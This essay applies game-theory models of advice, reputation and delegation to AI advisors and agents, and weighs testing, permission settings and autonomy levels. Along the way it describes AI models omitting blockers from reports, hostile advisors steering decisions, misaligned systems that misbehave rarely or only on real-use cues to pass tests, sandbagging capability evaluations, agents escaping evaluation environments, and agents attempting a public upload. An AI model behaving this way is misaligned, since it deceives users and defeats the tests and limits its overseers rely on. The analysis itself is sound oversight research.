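Researchers have also studied algorithms that learn only by playing the game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two such algorithms play each other, one as the advisor and one as the principal. The advisor's algorithm keeps a table of how well each message has done in each state. It usually sends the message with the best record for the current state, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table after every round. The principal's algorithm does the same for actions after each message. Neither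 algorithm starts with a language, so the messages have no meaning until both have learned to use them.

The state took one of six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. After enough rounds, the pairs nearly always settled on a partition equilibrium. They conveyed less information as the bias grew, and at biases between about 0.1 and 0.3 they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative.

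At smaller biases, the algorithms were vaguer than they needed to be. With steps of 0.2 between states, full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the algorithms were fully honest only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already moved to the less informative equilibrium that is the best available above 0.1. These algorithms sometimes revealed less than equilibrium permits, while people and prompted language models tend to reveal more. More experimentation brought the algorithms closer to the best equilibrium.

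In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the advisor did better than it would have by babbling, and the principal did worse than if she had ignored every message. This cannot happen in equilibrium, because the principal can always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that it happened because several actions were sometimes equally good for the principal. The result is worrying, even as a single case in a coarse simulation, because a principal who is still learning has no guarantee of doing at least as well as she would by ignoring the advisor.

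In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) kept the learning advisor but replaced the principal with one who always knows the advisor's current code and responds perfectly to it. Their example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts and can learn from their responses. They proved that when the bias is positive (above 0.025 with their 21 states), the algorithm never settles on an equilibrium.

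In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm grouped the highest states under one or more shared messages and kept changing its messages for the rest. If each lower state has its own message, the algorithm learns in each state that it does better with the message for a slightly higher one, so each message gradually comes to stand for a lower state. The message for the lowest state is eventually sent only in random trials, so the principal treats it as uninformative and responds with an action near 1/2. That action suits the algorithm in states near the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the cycle continues.

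This unstable language conveyed more information than the best equilibrium, and both sides had higher payoffs. But the principal benefits only because she keeps up with every change. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower principal would learn less, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. A host who sees one price suggestion a day is surely slower than the principal in their model. A language model that always adds 0.12 would be much easier for such a host to use, because the correction never changes.

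Even when the advisor and the principal had the same interests, the simulated algorithm usually stopped short of full honesty, though it achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from advice. Because the algorithm sometimes sends messages at random, the principal trusts each one a little less and chooses an action nearer the average. The algorithm then learns to exaggerate to offset her caution. Reducing the random trials very slowly nearly always led to full honesty when interests were aligned, but it lowered the advisor's payoff when there was a bias. A developer who doesn't know whether the interests conflict therefore can't pick one training schedule that works best in both cases.

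These algorithms are far simpler than language models, and what they learned depended on how the principal behaved. Still, algorithms rewarded for moving the principal's action learned to blur what they knew, at least in part of the range, which weakens any general claim that artificial advisors reveal more than serves their interests. A language model trained with rewards for sales or bookings would be closer to these algorithms' situation than the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues prompted were.

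### What deployed models leave unsaid

In all these games, the advisor must send a message about a single fact. In practice, an AI agent reports on a task with many details and can mislead its user by leaving one out.

In two tests, OpenAI's newest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this kind of failure under the heading "Blocker Deception". The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

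An omission is harder to correct for than an inflated number. Suppose, hypothetically, that an obstacle blocks one task in five and the model leaves out 10% of the obstacles it meets. When a report mentions no obstacle, there is then a 2.4% chance that the model left one out. If the model leaves out 30%, the chance rises to 7%. The user can't recover what is missing from a particular report by subtracting something. She can only put somewhat less trust in every report that mentions no obstacle. Such a report is vague in the same way as a "high" message in a partition equilibrium.

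The word "deception" suggests a motive, which the test results alone do not establish. If training rewards reports that look like finished work, a model could learn to omit whatever would spoil that impression. But OpenAI also advertises that both models use fewer output tokens, the units in which models produce text, and a model that writes less may leave out an obstacle along with other details. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This fits both explanations, but makes it unlikely that the models simply failed to notice the obstacles, since an instruction to report something helps only if the model has detected it.

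Disclosure theory probably explains why the instructions work. The user can check whether a file is missing, so a statement about it is not pure cheap talk. If the model has to state whether every file was present, it can no longer hide a missing file by staying silent and would have to write something false that she could catch. Similarly, an upward-biased advisor in the Crawford–Sobel game reveals everything once he can prove that the state is at least as high as he claims.

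A user of an AI agent can demand such statements only about obstacles she thinks of. She can ask for statements about missing files and failed tests, but a long task can go wrong in ways she didn't anticipate. A general instruction to mention anything that got in the way covers those too, but it lets the model decide what counts as an obstacle.

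## Advice from an AI system that may be aligned or hostile

A listener who knows how much a language model adds to the truth can subtract that bias, but otherwise she has to guess it. Suppose an advisor always names his own favourite action, his bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, and the listener's loss is the square of her error. Her best correction is to subtract the average bias, 0.1, which leaves her 0.1 away from the right action in either case, for a loss of 0.01. Her expected loss after the best correction is the variance of the bias, so she can lose less from a large bias that she knows than from a small one that she has to guess.

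The decision maker cannot correct the advice by subtracting a bias if the advisor may want the opposite of what she wants. Suppose the right action is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the advisor, who always knows which, is equally likely to be a friend who tells the truth or an enemy who lies. When he says "1", the chance that the right action is 1 is still one half, so his advice is worthless to her. To use it, she has to find out which kind of advisor he is, and the natural way is to track his record.

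### Credibility built up and spent

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor can show he is reliable only through his actions. An enemy has a reason to give good advice for a while, because a good record makes his eventual lie more damaging.

In a version with two decisions, the state each time is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The principal loses the square of the gap between her decision and the state, and an enemy gains the same amount. A friend always tells the truth. The principal initially thinks the advisor is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. She learns the true state after each decision, so an enemy who lies the first time reveals himself and has no influence on the second decision. If the second decision matters five times as much as the first, then in equilibrium an enemy tells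 the truth the first time with probability 0.63 and, if he does, lies the second time. One true report therefore raises her confidence that the advisor is a friend only from 50% to 61%.

If the second decision matters 100 times as much as the first, an enemy tells the truth the first time with probability 0.96, and a true report raises the decision maker's confidence that the advisor is a friend to just 51%. A good record on small matters is therefore poor evidence about an advisor who may be waiting for a large one. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies Sobel's argument to politics, where an enemy has the same incentive to behave like a friend.

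People seem to trust a good record more than they should. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), senders and receivers played a long game in which one early round counted for more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders whose interests opposed the receiver's told the truth until that round and then lied. This earned them more than the other strategies they used. Most receivers who had heard no lie before the key round were no more cautious when it came. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely, which here probably means judging a sender by his past reports without considering what the current round is worth to him.

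### Honest advisors who protect their reputation

Judging advisors by their records can also make an aligned advisor's advice worse. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) gives the example of a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If he said what he thought about Cuba, officials might discount his advice on everything else.

In Morris's model, the state is again 0 or 1, and there are two decisions. The advisor's evidence is right with a fixed probability, for example 3/4. A good advisor wants what the principal wants, while a biased one always wants the highest possible action. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely, a good advisor is honest, and a biased one always says "1". If the principal hears "0", she knows the advisor is good and chooses 0.25. If she hears "1", she chooses only 0.58, because a biased advisor says "1"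 whatever the evidence.

The message also changes the decision maker's confidence that the advisor is good. Saying "0" raises it from 50% to 100%. Saying "1" lowers it to 20% if he turns out to be wrong, and to 43% even if he turns out to be right.

A good advisor with evidence for 1 must therefore weigh a better decision now against being believed later. If a biased advisor cares equally about the two decisions, honesty remains an equilibrium until the later decision matters about 12 times as much to the good advisor as the present one. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the first report conveys no information. As good advisors say "0" more often, the principal learns less from it, so a false "0" does less harm to the present decision and becomes even more tempting.

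Keeping track of an advisor's record can still make biased advisors moderate what they say, and it helps the principal learn which kind of advisor she has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

The problem doesn't arise in Sobel's model, because an enemy wants the wrong action in both states, so telling the truth never makes a friend look like an enemy. It requires that the suspected bias have a known direction and that the advisor sometimes be mistaken, since the principal could otherwise judge him by whether he was right. Both conditions seem plausible for AI systems. If users abandon a shopping assistant that seems to push expensive products, even a well-aligned assistant trained to keep users could learn to recommend the cheap product when the expensive one is better.

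### One cap for agents of unknown bias

A principal who delegates could try to sort agents by letting them choose among several sets of permitted actions. Caps alone will not sort them, because every agent with an upward bias takes the highest cap on offer. She can make a high cap less attractive by banning some of the actions below it. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows when this is worthwhile, assuming that each party's loss is the distance between the action and that party's ideal action, raised to some power. If the power is 2 or more, the principal should set one cap for everybody. If it is less than 2 and every possible bias is below 1/2, she should offer a choice.

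In the standard example the power is exactly 2, so a single cap is best. As long as it exceeds the largest possible bias, the best cap is

1 − √(average of b²).

If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the principal's best single cap is 0.71. If she knew which agent she had, she would set the cap at 0.9 or 0.6 respectively, and her expected loss would be 0.042 instead of 0.047, so not knowing adds fairly little to her loss here. The single cap is below 0.75, the midpoint of the two separate caps, because it depends on the squares of the biases, which gives the larger bias extra weight.

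An example close to one of Tanner's shows how sorting works when the loss is simply the size of the miss. The best common cap for the same two agents is then 0.75. The principal could instead offer two sets:

- every action up to 0.75, except those strictly between 0.4 and 0.6
- every action from 0.4 to 0.74

The agent with a bias of 0.1 often wants low actions, so he chooses the set with the gap. The agent with a bias of 0.4 never wants an action below 0.4, and he accepts a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. The principal gains from that lower cap. The gap does not hurt her, because it makes the other agent's misses smaller in some states and larger in others by the same amount. With squared losses, the larger misses would outweigh the smaller ones.

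Tanner's agents are all biased in the same direction, and a cap does little to restrain an agent who wants the worst outcome. Suppose the agent in the standard example is either perfectly aligned or hostile, and a hostile agent picks the permitted action farthest from the state. If the principal permits every action within a distance w of 1/2, her expected loss is 2(1/2 − w)³/3 with an aligned agent and 1/12 + w/2 + w² with a hostile one. At a 10% chance of hostility, she does best to permit actions from about 0.24 to 0.76, and she loses 0.036 on average. She would lose the same amount under the best cap with an agent whose known bias was 0.23. Once hostility is at least as likely as alignment, she should permit only 1/2 and decide without him.

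### Limiting what the AI sees

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who controls what an AI system sees instead of what it may do. She decides which patients receive a risky treatment, such as an operation for an irregular heartbeat. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or hostile and tries to minimize her payoff.

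Suppose she knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment. Without the AI she treats nobody and gets 0, since treating everyone would give her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

She now lets the AI see an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. She knows the group sizes, but not how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and she treats a group if its reported share is at least half. She can't check either share on its own, but together they must imply that 40% of all patients need treatment.

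In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. She treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits her data. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

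A less informative attribute would limit both the gain and the damage. If it singles out slightly less than 20% of patients, she gets nearly 0.2 at best, when they all need treatment, and nearly −0.2 at worst, when none do. The AI can't trick her into treating everyone else, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, and she would know the report was false.

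This protection disappears when the group reaches 20%. The AI can then claim that exactly half of the other 80% need treatment, which fits her data, and the worst case falls from −0.2 to −0.4. With a group of 30%, the best case is 0.3 and the worst is −0.5.

Fudenberg and Liang plot the worst case against the best case for every choice of attributes. The efficient frontier consists of the pairs for which she can't improve one case without making the other worse. In this example, the frontier is two straight lines that meet at what they call the hedge point, where she reveals a group of just under 20%. Between no information and the hedge point, raising the best case by 0.1 lowers the worst case by 0.1. Between the hedge point and full trust, the same gain lowers the worst case by 0.2. She reaches the points along this second line by choosing at random between the attributes at its two ends,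 which is better than using an attribute of intermediate size.

A designer who weights the two cases by her estimate of the chance of hostility would compare these averages:

| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case | Average at 10% hostility | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of 40% (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| A group of just under 20% (hedge) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
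| Nothing (distrust) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should trust the AI fully if the weight on the worst case is below 1/3, hedge if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and show the AI nothing if it is above 1/2.

Reading the weights as probabilities may overstate how useful the AI is, because the best case also assumes that the attribute predicts need perfectly. If the attribute is unrelated to need, an aligned AI adds nothing, but a hostile one can still persuade her to treat the larger group, in which only 40% need treatment, leaving her 0.12 worse off. A designer who suspects that an attribute is useless therefore has a reason to withhold it even from an AI that is probably aligned.

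### Why the designer should single out small groups

The size of the group determines how many patients' treatment the AI can change. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept the mistreatment of at most 10%. She can reveal an attribute that singles out 10% of patients, or several rarer ones that together single out 10%. Whatever the AI reports, it cannot get the other 90% treated, because that would require at least 45% of all patients to need treatment.

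When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, this protection holds for any group up to the full share who need it. The frontier is then a single straight line, and she switches directly from trust to distrust at a weight of 1/2. The same is true when more than two thirds need treatment. A hostile AI can lie most freely when close to half of patients need treatment, because it can then make a plausible case for treating almost any group.

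With several types of patient, the designer should start hedging against the AI on one type at a time. Fudenberg and Liang consider two types, in which 65% and 52% of patients need treatment. Without advice she would treat everyone, so the AI matters only if it persuades her to leave some patients untreated. By their formulas, she should start hedging on the 65% type when the weight on the worst case reaches 0.125, and then let the AI single out at most 30% of those patients. She should hedge on the 52% type only when the weight reaches about 0.48, because hedging there lets the AI single out only 4% of patients and gives up nearly all of its value.

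She may also know something about how much an attribute could reveal. Some patterns of irregular heartbeat might prove that a patient needs the operation, while no pattern could rule it out. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and she puts equal weight on the best and worst cases, so an attribute without such limits has an expected gain of zero. By Fudenberg and Liang's formula, she should look for an attribute that identifies 16% of all patients as certain to need treatment and leaves everyone else with at least a 16% chance of needing it. Her best case is then 0.16. Her worst is only −0.11, because some of the patients whom a hostile AI gets treated by mistake do need it. With attributes of this kind, she should keep using the AI until the weight on the worst case reaches 0.71.

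### What the all-or-nothing picture leaves out

Fudenberg and Liang model an AI whose preferences are either identical to the designer's or exactly opposed to them, and leave partial alignment for future work. This omission matters because a partially aligned system can be dangerous in different circumstances from a hostile one.

Suppose the AI shares the designer's payoffs but also gains 0.5 for every patient treated, perhaps because its developer sells the treatment. She again shows it an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI gets 0.6 when she treats them and −0.3 when she treats the others, so it tells the truth and she gets the full 0.4. If the attribute has nothing to do with need, the AI prefers as many treatments as possible, so it claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment.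 She treats that group and loses 0.12.

A hostile AI does the most damage when the attribute is highly informative. An AI with a commission is harmless then, but gives misleading advice when the attribute is useless. A designer who feared a commission would therefore want to reveal the most predictive attribute she could find, while one who feared hostility would reveal only enough to single out a small group. The hedge point is a sensible precaution against a hostile AI, but it could waste much of the value of a system whose aims are only slightly wrong.

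The model also has a single round of decisions, so the AI cannot build a reputation or exploit one. The AI always knows the truth, so the model leaves out doubt about the AI's competence.

### Tests that look like real use

The enemy in Sobel's model can time his lie because he knows when the important decision has arrived. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what a principal can achieve by hiding that moment from an AI system. She cannot restrict the system's options or punish it, but she can simulate the task as often as she likes before releasing the system. The system has imperfect recall, so it cannot tell whether it is facing a test or the real task. This assumption would be strange for a human employee, but developers can start each copy of an AI system without any memory of earlier tasks.

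A misaligned system that can't tell tests from real use has to behave the same way in both. The tests will probably screen it out before release if it misbehaves often, and if it misbehaves rarely enough to pass, they have disciplined it, because it will also do little harm in real use. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who commits to a testing procedure can screen or discipline the system as effectively as she likes by running enough tests. Screening still works if she can't commit, but testing then helps only if the system has imperfect recall.

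Testing can keep a misaligned system from being released or make it misbehave less often, depending on what the system wants. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. A misaligned assistant gains 1 each time it writes insecure code after release and gets 0 if it isn't released. If writing secure code is also worth 0 to it, its best plan is to misbehave on about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. With 10,000 tests, it would misbehave on about one task in 10,000 and still pass 37% of the time, so the extra tests reduce the harm without catching it more often. If writing secure code is instead worth −1 to it, it gains from release only if it misbehaves more than half the time, and then it is almost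 certain to fail the tests.

### When more tests do not help

If a system can always tell tests from real use, it can behave well in every test and misbehave in real use. Kovařík and colleagues, including all three who wrote the earlier proof, also consider a system that can only sometimes tell them apart. In that case, most tasks contain no clue, but a few contain something that could appear only in a test or only in real use.

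Suppose tasks in real use often contain a clue that proves they are real. A misaligned system can then behave well on every task without such a clue and misbehave on those with one. It passes every test, so the tests, however many there are, neither catch it nor reduce the harm it does after release.

The result is different if clues often appear in tests but hardly ever in real use. A task without a clue is then probably real, so the system may misbehave on it. Some tests will also happen to lack a clue, so running more tests can raise the chance of catching the system misbehaving. An unconvincing test may therefore be less harmful than a feature of real use that no test reproduces. A developer who can't make her tests fully realistic might do better to remove such features from the tasks she gives the system after release.

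This qualifies the earlier proof more than it contradicts it. Chen and colleagues found that screening still works when the system gets some information about whether a task is real. It runs into difficulty when real use contains clues that tests almost never contain. The argument also assumes that the evaluator recognises misbehaviour when she sees it. If the system can write insecure code that looks like an honest mistake, it can do so in every test and still pass.

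The value of a passed test also affects how much Fudenberg and Liang's designer should reveal. Suppose she starts with a 40% chance that the AI is hostile, which is high enough that she should hedge. If a hostile system passes 37% of the time and an aligned one always passes, a pass lowers the chance of hostility to about 20%, and she should show the AI the full attribute. If a hostile system can wait for a clue that appears only in real use, a pass leaves the chance at 40%, and she should keep to the smaller group.

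## How much autonomy to give an AI agent

After testing an AI system, a company still has to decide what the system may do on its own. Most likely, the system is capable but its aims differ a little from the company's. Herrmann and colleagues model the choice as a decision under uncertainty by a principal (here, the company) who is unsure what the agent believes and wants. She compares the outcome she expects if she delegates a decision with the outcome she expects if she makes it herself. Whether she should delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values align with hers, and its reach, meaning the options and problems that are open to it but not to her.

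Greater accuracy can make up for weaker alignment. In the standard example, if the agent sees the state imperfectly and chooses its best estimate plus its bias b, the principal's expected loss is b² plus the variance the agent fails to remove. If she decides alone, her expected loss is the full variance, 1/12. An agent with a bias of 0.1 is therefore worth using if it removes at least 12% of the variance, and one with a bias of 0.2 if it removes at least 48%. Above a bias of 0.289, she does better deciding alone even if the agent sees the state perfectly.

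### Handing over every decision

Herrmann and colleagues begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs from her only in its beliefs. They cite a 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and others, which states that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to this agent if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any number t, if she learns only that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t.

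An overconfident forecaster fails this condition even if it has more information than the principal. Suppose it puts the chance of rain at 90% on half of all days and at 10% on the rest, when the true chances are 70% and 30%. The principal can't tell the two kinds of day apart, so she would say 50% every day. If a bet wins 1 when it rains and loses 1 when it doesn't, she earns 0.2 on average by delegating and nothing by deciding alone, so she should delegate. If the bet loses 4 when it stays dry, the forecaster still accepts it on days when it forecasts a 90% chance of rain. Delegating then loses her 0.25 on average, so she should refuse the bet herself.

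Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may differ as well, a principal is willing to delegate every decision only if she and the agent agree almost perfectly. Whenever she would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer that act too.

The condition is so strict because "every decision" includes those in which the principal has nothing to learn from the agent. In the standard example, letting an agent with a bias of 0.1 choose any action cuts her loss from 0.083 to 0.01. But if she already knows that the state is 0.4 and the only options are 0.4 and 0.5, she would pick 0.4 and the agent would pick 0.5. Any difference in values makes delegation worse for her in some decision of this kind.

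Herrmann and colleagues think the result helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable systems. The result is less worrying for people who want an agent for one kind of work, since nobody delegates decisions of every kind to a coding agent.

### The rain bet

Their example of a limited task is a bet on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Somebody will offer her a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. Before she knows x, she has to decide whether to let an agent choose whether to buy it. The agent shares her values and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes its estimates are much too cautious, and that rain is certain when the agent estimates 60% and impossible when it estimates 40%.

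She should delegate, whatever the price turns out to be. At prices below 0.4 the agent always buys, and above 0.6 it never buys, just as she would have done herself. Between those prices it buys only when rain is coming. At a price of 0.5, delegating earns her 0.25 on average, compared with nothing if she decides alone.

She and the agent still disagree about some tickets. If a ticket costs 0.9 and the agent's forecast is 60%, she would want to buy it because she thinks rain is then certain, but the agent would refuse. This disagreement does no harm if the plain bet is the only decision. But suppose the ticket costs 0.9 and the sale goes ahead only if the agent's forecast is 60%. She would accept and gain 0.1 whenever the sale happened, while the agent would decline. The theorem about universal delegation assumes that she might face decisions like this one, which depend on the agent's beliefs,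 and that the agent is certain what it believes.

A small difference in values need not make delegating the original bet harmful either. If the agent earns a commission of 0.1 on each ticket, it buys at prices up to 0.7 when it expects rain and up to 0.5 when it doesn't, and delegating still never leaves her worse off than deciding alone. At a commission of 0.2, it would buy at 0.55 even when it doesn't expect rain, and she would lose by delegating at that price.

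The example compares delegation only with deciding without the forecast. If the unpaid agent told her its forecast, she could buy whenever it said 60%. At a price of 0.3, she would earn 0.35 on average, compared with 0.2 from letting the agent choose.

### How reach changes the choice

An agent with more options than the principal may be worth using even if it knows no more than she does. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with boxes that can be opened or left closed. The principal can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one closed, so if each box is equally likely to come up, she earns an average of 0.67 per box. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also reach two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so it would earn her 1.9 per box.

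The difference of 1.23 is the most that misalignment could cost her per box before she stopped delegating. If the agent kept 1 each time, she would still get 0.9. Herrmann and colleagues' scoring rule gives a difference of 1.46, because it also penalizes each party for winnings missed by sensibly leaving a box closed. By that rule she would accept a fee of 1.3, which would leave her with 0.6, less than she would get without delegating. Plain averages seem safer when the two parties face different problems.

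What an agent has access to can also make it not worth using. Suppose a misaligned agent can open a sixth box that lowers the principal's payoff by 12 on average, and it opens the box because it gains from doing so. Her average payoff falls to −0.42. An aligned agent would leave the box closed. If the principal can lock the box, the misaligned agent is worth using again.

In principle, even a hostile agent could be worth using, if its worst option were better for the principal than the best she could do without it. This rarely seems likely with AI agents, because their extra options usually include bad ones. For example, an agent that can repair a company's database can normally delete it too.

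### Scales of autonomy

Developers control an agent partly by choosing which tools it can use and partly by choosing how much it can do without involving a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls the first agency and the second autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

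Their five levels of autonomy describe the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and directs |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or an action needs sign-off |
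| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the user can only watch or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues apply all five levels of autonomy to one agent asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis herself. At level 4, the agent shows her the plan without asking for comments and interrupts her only for things like passwords. Because the same agent can work at any level, they argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be made to ask before every step.

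Other scales divide autonomy differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale from A0, where the system only observes, to A4, where it can pass some of its authority to other agents. The middle levels closely match the economic models. At A1 the system is an advisor, at A2 it acts only after a person approves, and at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, like an agent with a delegation set. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

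Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. To find an agent's level, the evaluator would run it without help, then increase user involvement until it succeeded often enough. Because this test measures how much help the agent needs, an agent that needs none but pursues the wrong aim when nobody is watching would be rated level 5. A certificate based on this test alone would therefore be a weak reason to leave the agent unsupervised.

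### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use the approval settings in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

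Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving actions in advance. That is plausible, but an agent that no longer stops for approval also gives its user more chances to interrupt it. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before 750 sessions, so the figures could partly reflect which users remain.

Users' trust in models seems to grow separately from the models' abilities. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for how long models worked independently rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

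In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. An automated check now reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar option, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as passing final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

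Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that step-by-step approval had stopped working. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests.

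The company collected these figures on its own product, and the testers were working on somebody else's code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on her own project. But their carelessness would have to account for a very large gap. The decline within sessions also fits the evidence on habituation among code reviewers better than it fits growing trust, since the dangerous command was just as dangerous at the end of a session as at the start.

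Users approved less readily when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. People seem to consider a few large choices carefully but give very little attention to hundreds of small ones. This favours something like Feng and colleagues' level 3, where the agent consults the user about direction, over a version of level 4 that asks for approval of each command.

### How far permissions resemble delegation sets

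A permission setting is like a delegation set in that the principal rules out some actions and the agent picks what it likes from the rest. The cap result shows how well this can work when the actions lie along a line, but it also depends on other conditions that rarely hold on a computer.

In the standard example, an agent that is barred from choosing 0.95 chooses 0.9 instead, which is nearly as good for the principal. Computer actions don't lie on a scale like this, and the agent's next choice may be far worse for her than the one she blocked. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it and asked the user what to do.

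The principal must also be able to list the actions she permits. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, so a single rule of this kind comes close to full delegation. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores rules this broad.

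Even a careful list can't settle cases that depend on context. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. Park uses the theory of incomplete contracts to make the general point that nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so much depends on who controls the decisions the contract leaves open.

Anthropic's check takes into account where the code is going. A delegation set can't adapt in this way, because the principal never sees the state and so has to permit the same actions in every state. But the check can misread the situation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to get past it, and after improvements it still missed 7% of them. Anthropic therefore still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

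Delegation models assume that an agent cannot choose an action outside the permitted set, but in practice such limits can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went outside their evaluation environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The reliability of a limit matters more when the agent's bias is larger. At a bias of 0.1, the principal loses 0.0087 if the best cap holds and 0.01 if it fails completely, so enforcement hardly matters. At a bias of 0.4, she loses 0.075 if the cap holds and 0.16 if it fails. She would lose 0.083 by deciding alone, so delegating under the cap is worthwhile only if it fails less than about 10% of the time. Limits are therefore a less dependable reason to delegate when the principal relies on them more. An agent that tries to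 escape its limits will presumably also make them fail more often.

The models also fix the agent's bias in advance. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) lets the bias vary with the system's capability. The principal tests the system and sets a cap based on the result. A system can hide its ability by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging), but it cannot fake ability it lacks.

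In the earlier example, two equally likely systems have biases of 0.1 and 0.4, and the best separate caps for them are 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose now that only the more capable system can pass a hard test.

If the capable system has the smaller bias, she can promise a cap of 0.9 to any system that passes. The capable system gains by passing and the other can't pass, so she does as well as if she knew everything, with an expected loss of 0.042. If the capable system has the larger bias, she would want to give less freedom to a system that passes, so the capable system would fail on purpose to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is useless in this case. Her best option is a single cap for both systems, here about 0.71, with an expected loss of 0.047.

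This is relevant to the safety policies of the large AI companies, which require stronger safeguards for models that score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model expected a high score to reduce its freedom and cared about that, it would have a reason to score low. The loss in the example is small, and the result covers only caps set after a single capability test, but it suggests that such policies need a way to detect when a model deliberately scores low.

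The gap may also depend on the task. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that behaves well on easy work may therefore have a larger effective bias when people go on to give it harder work.

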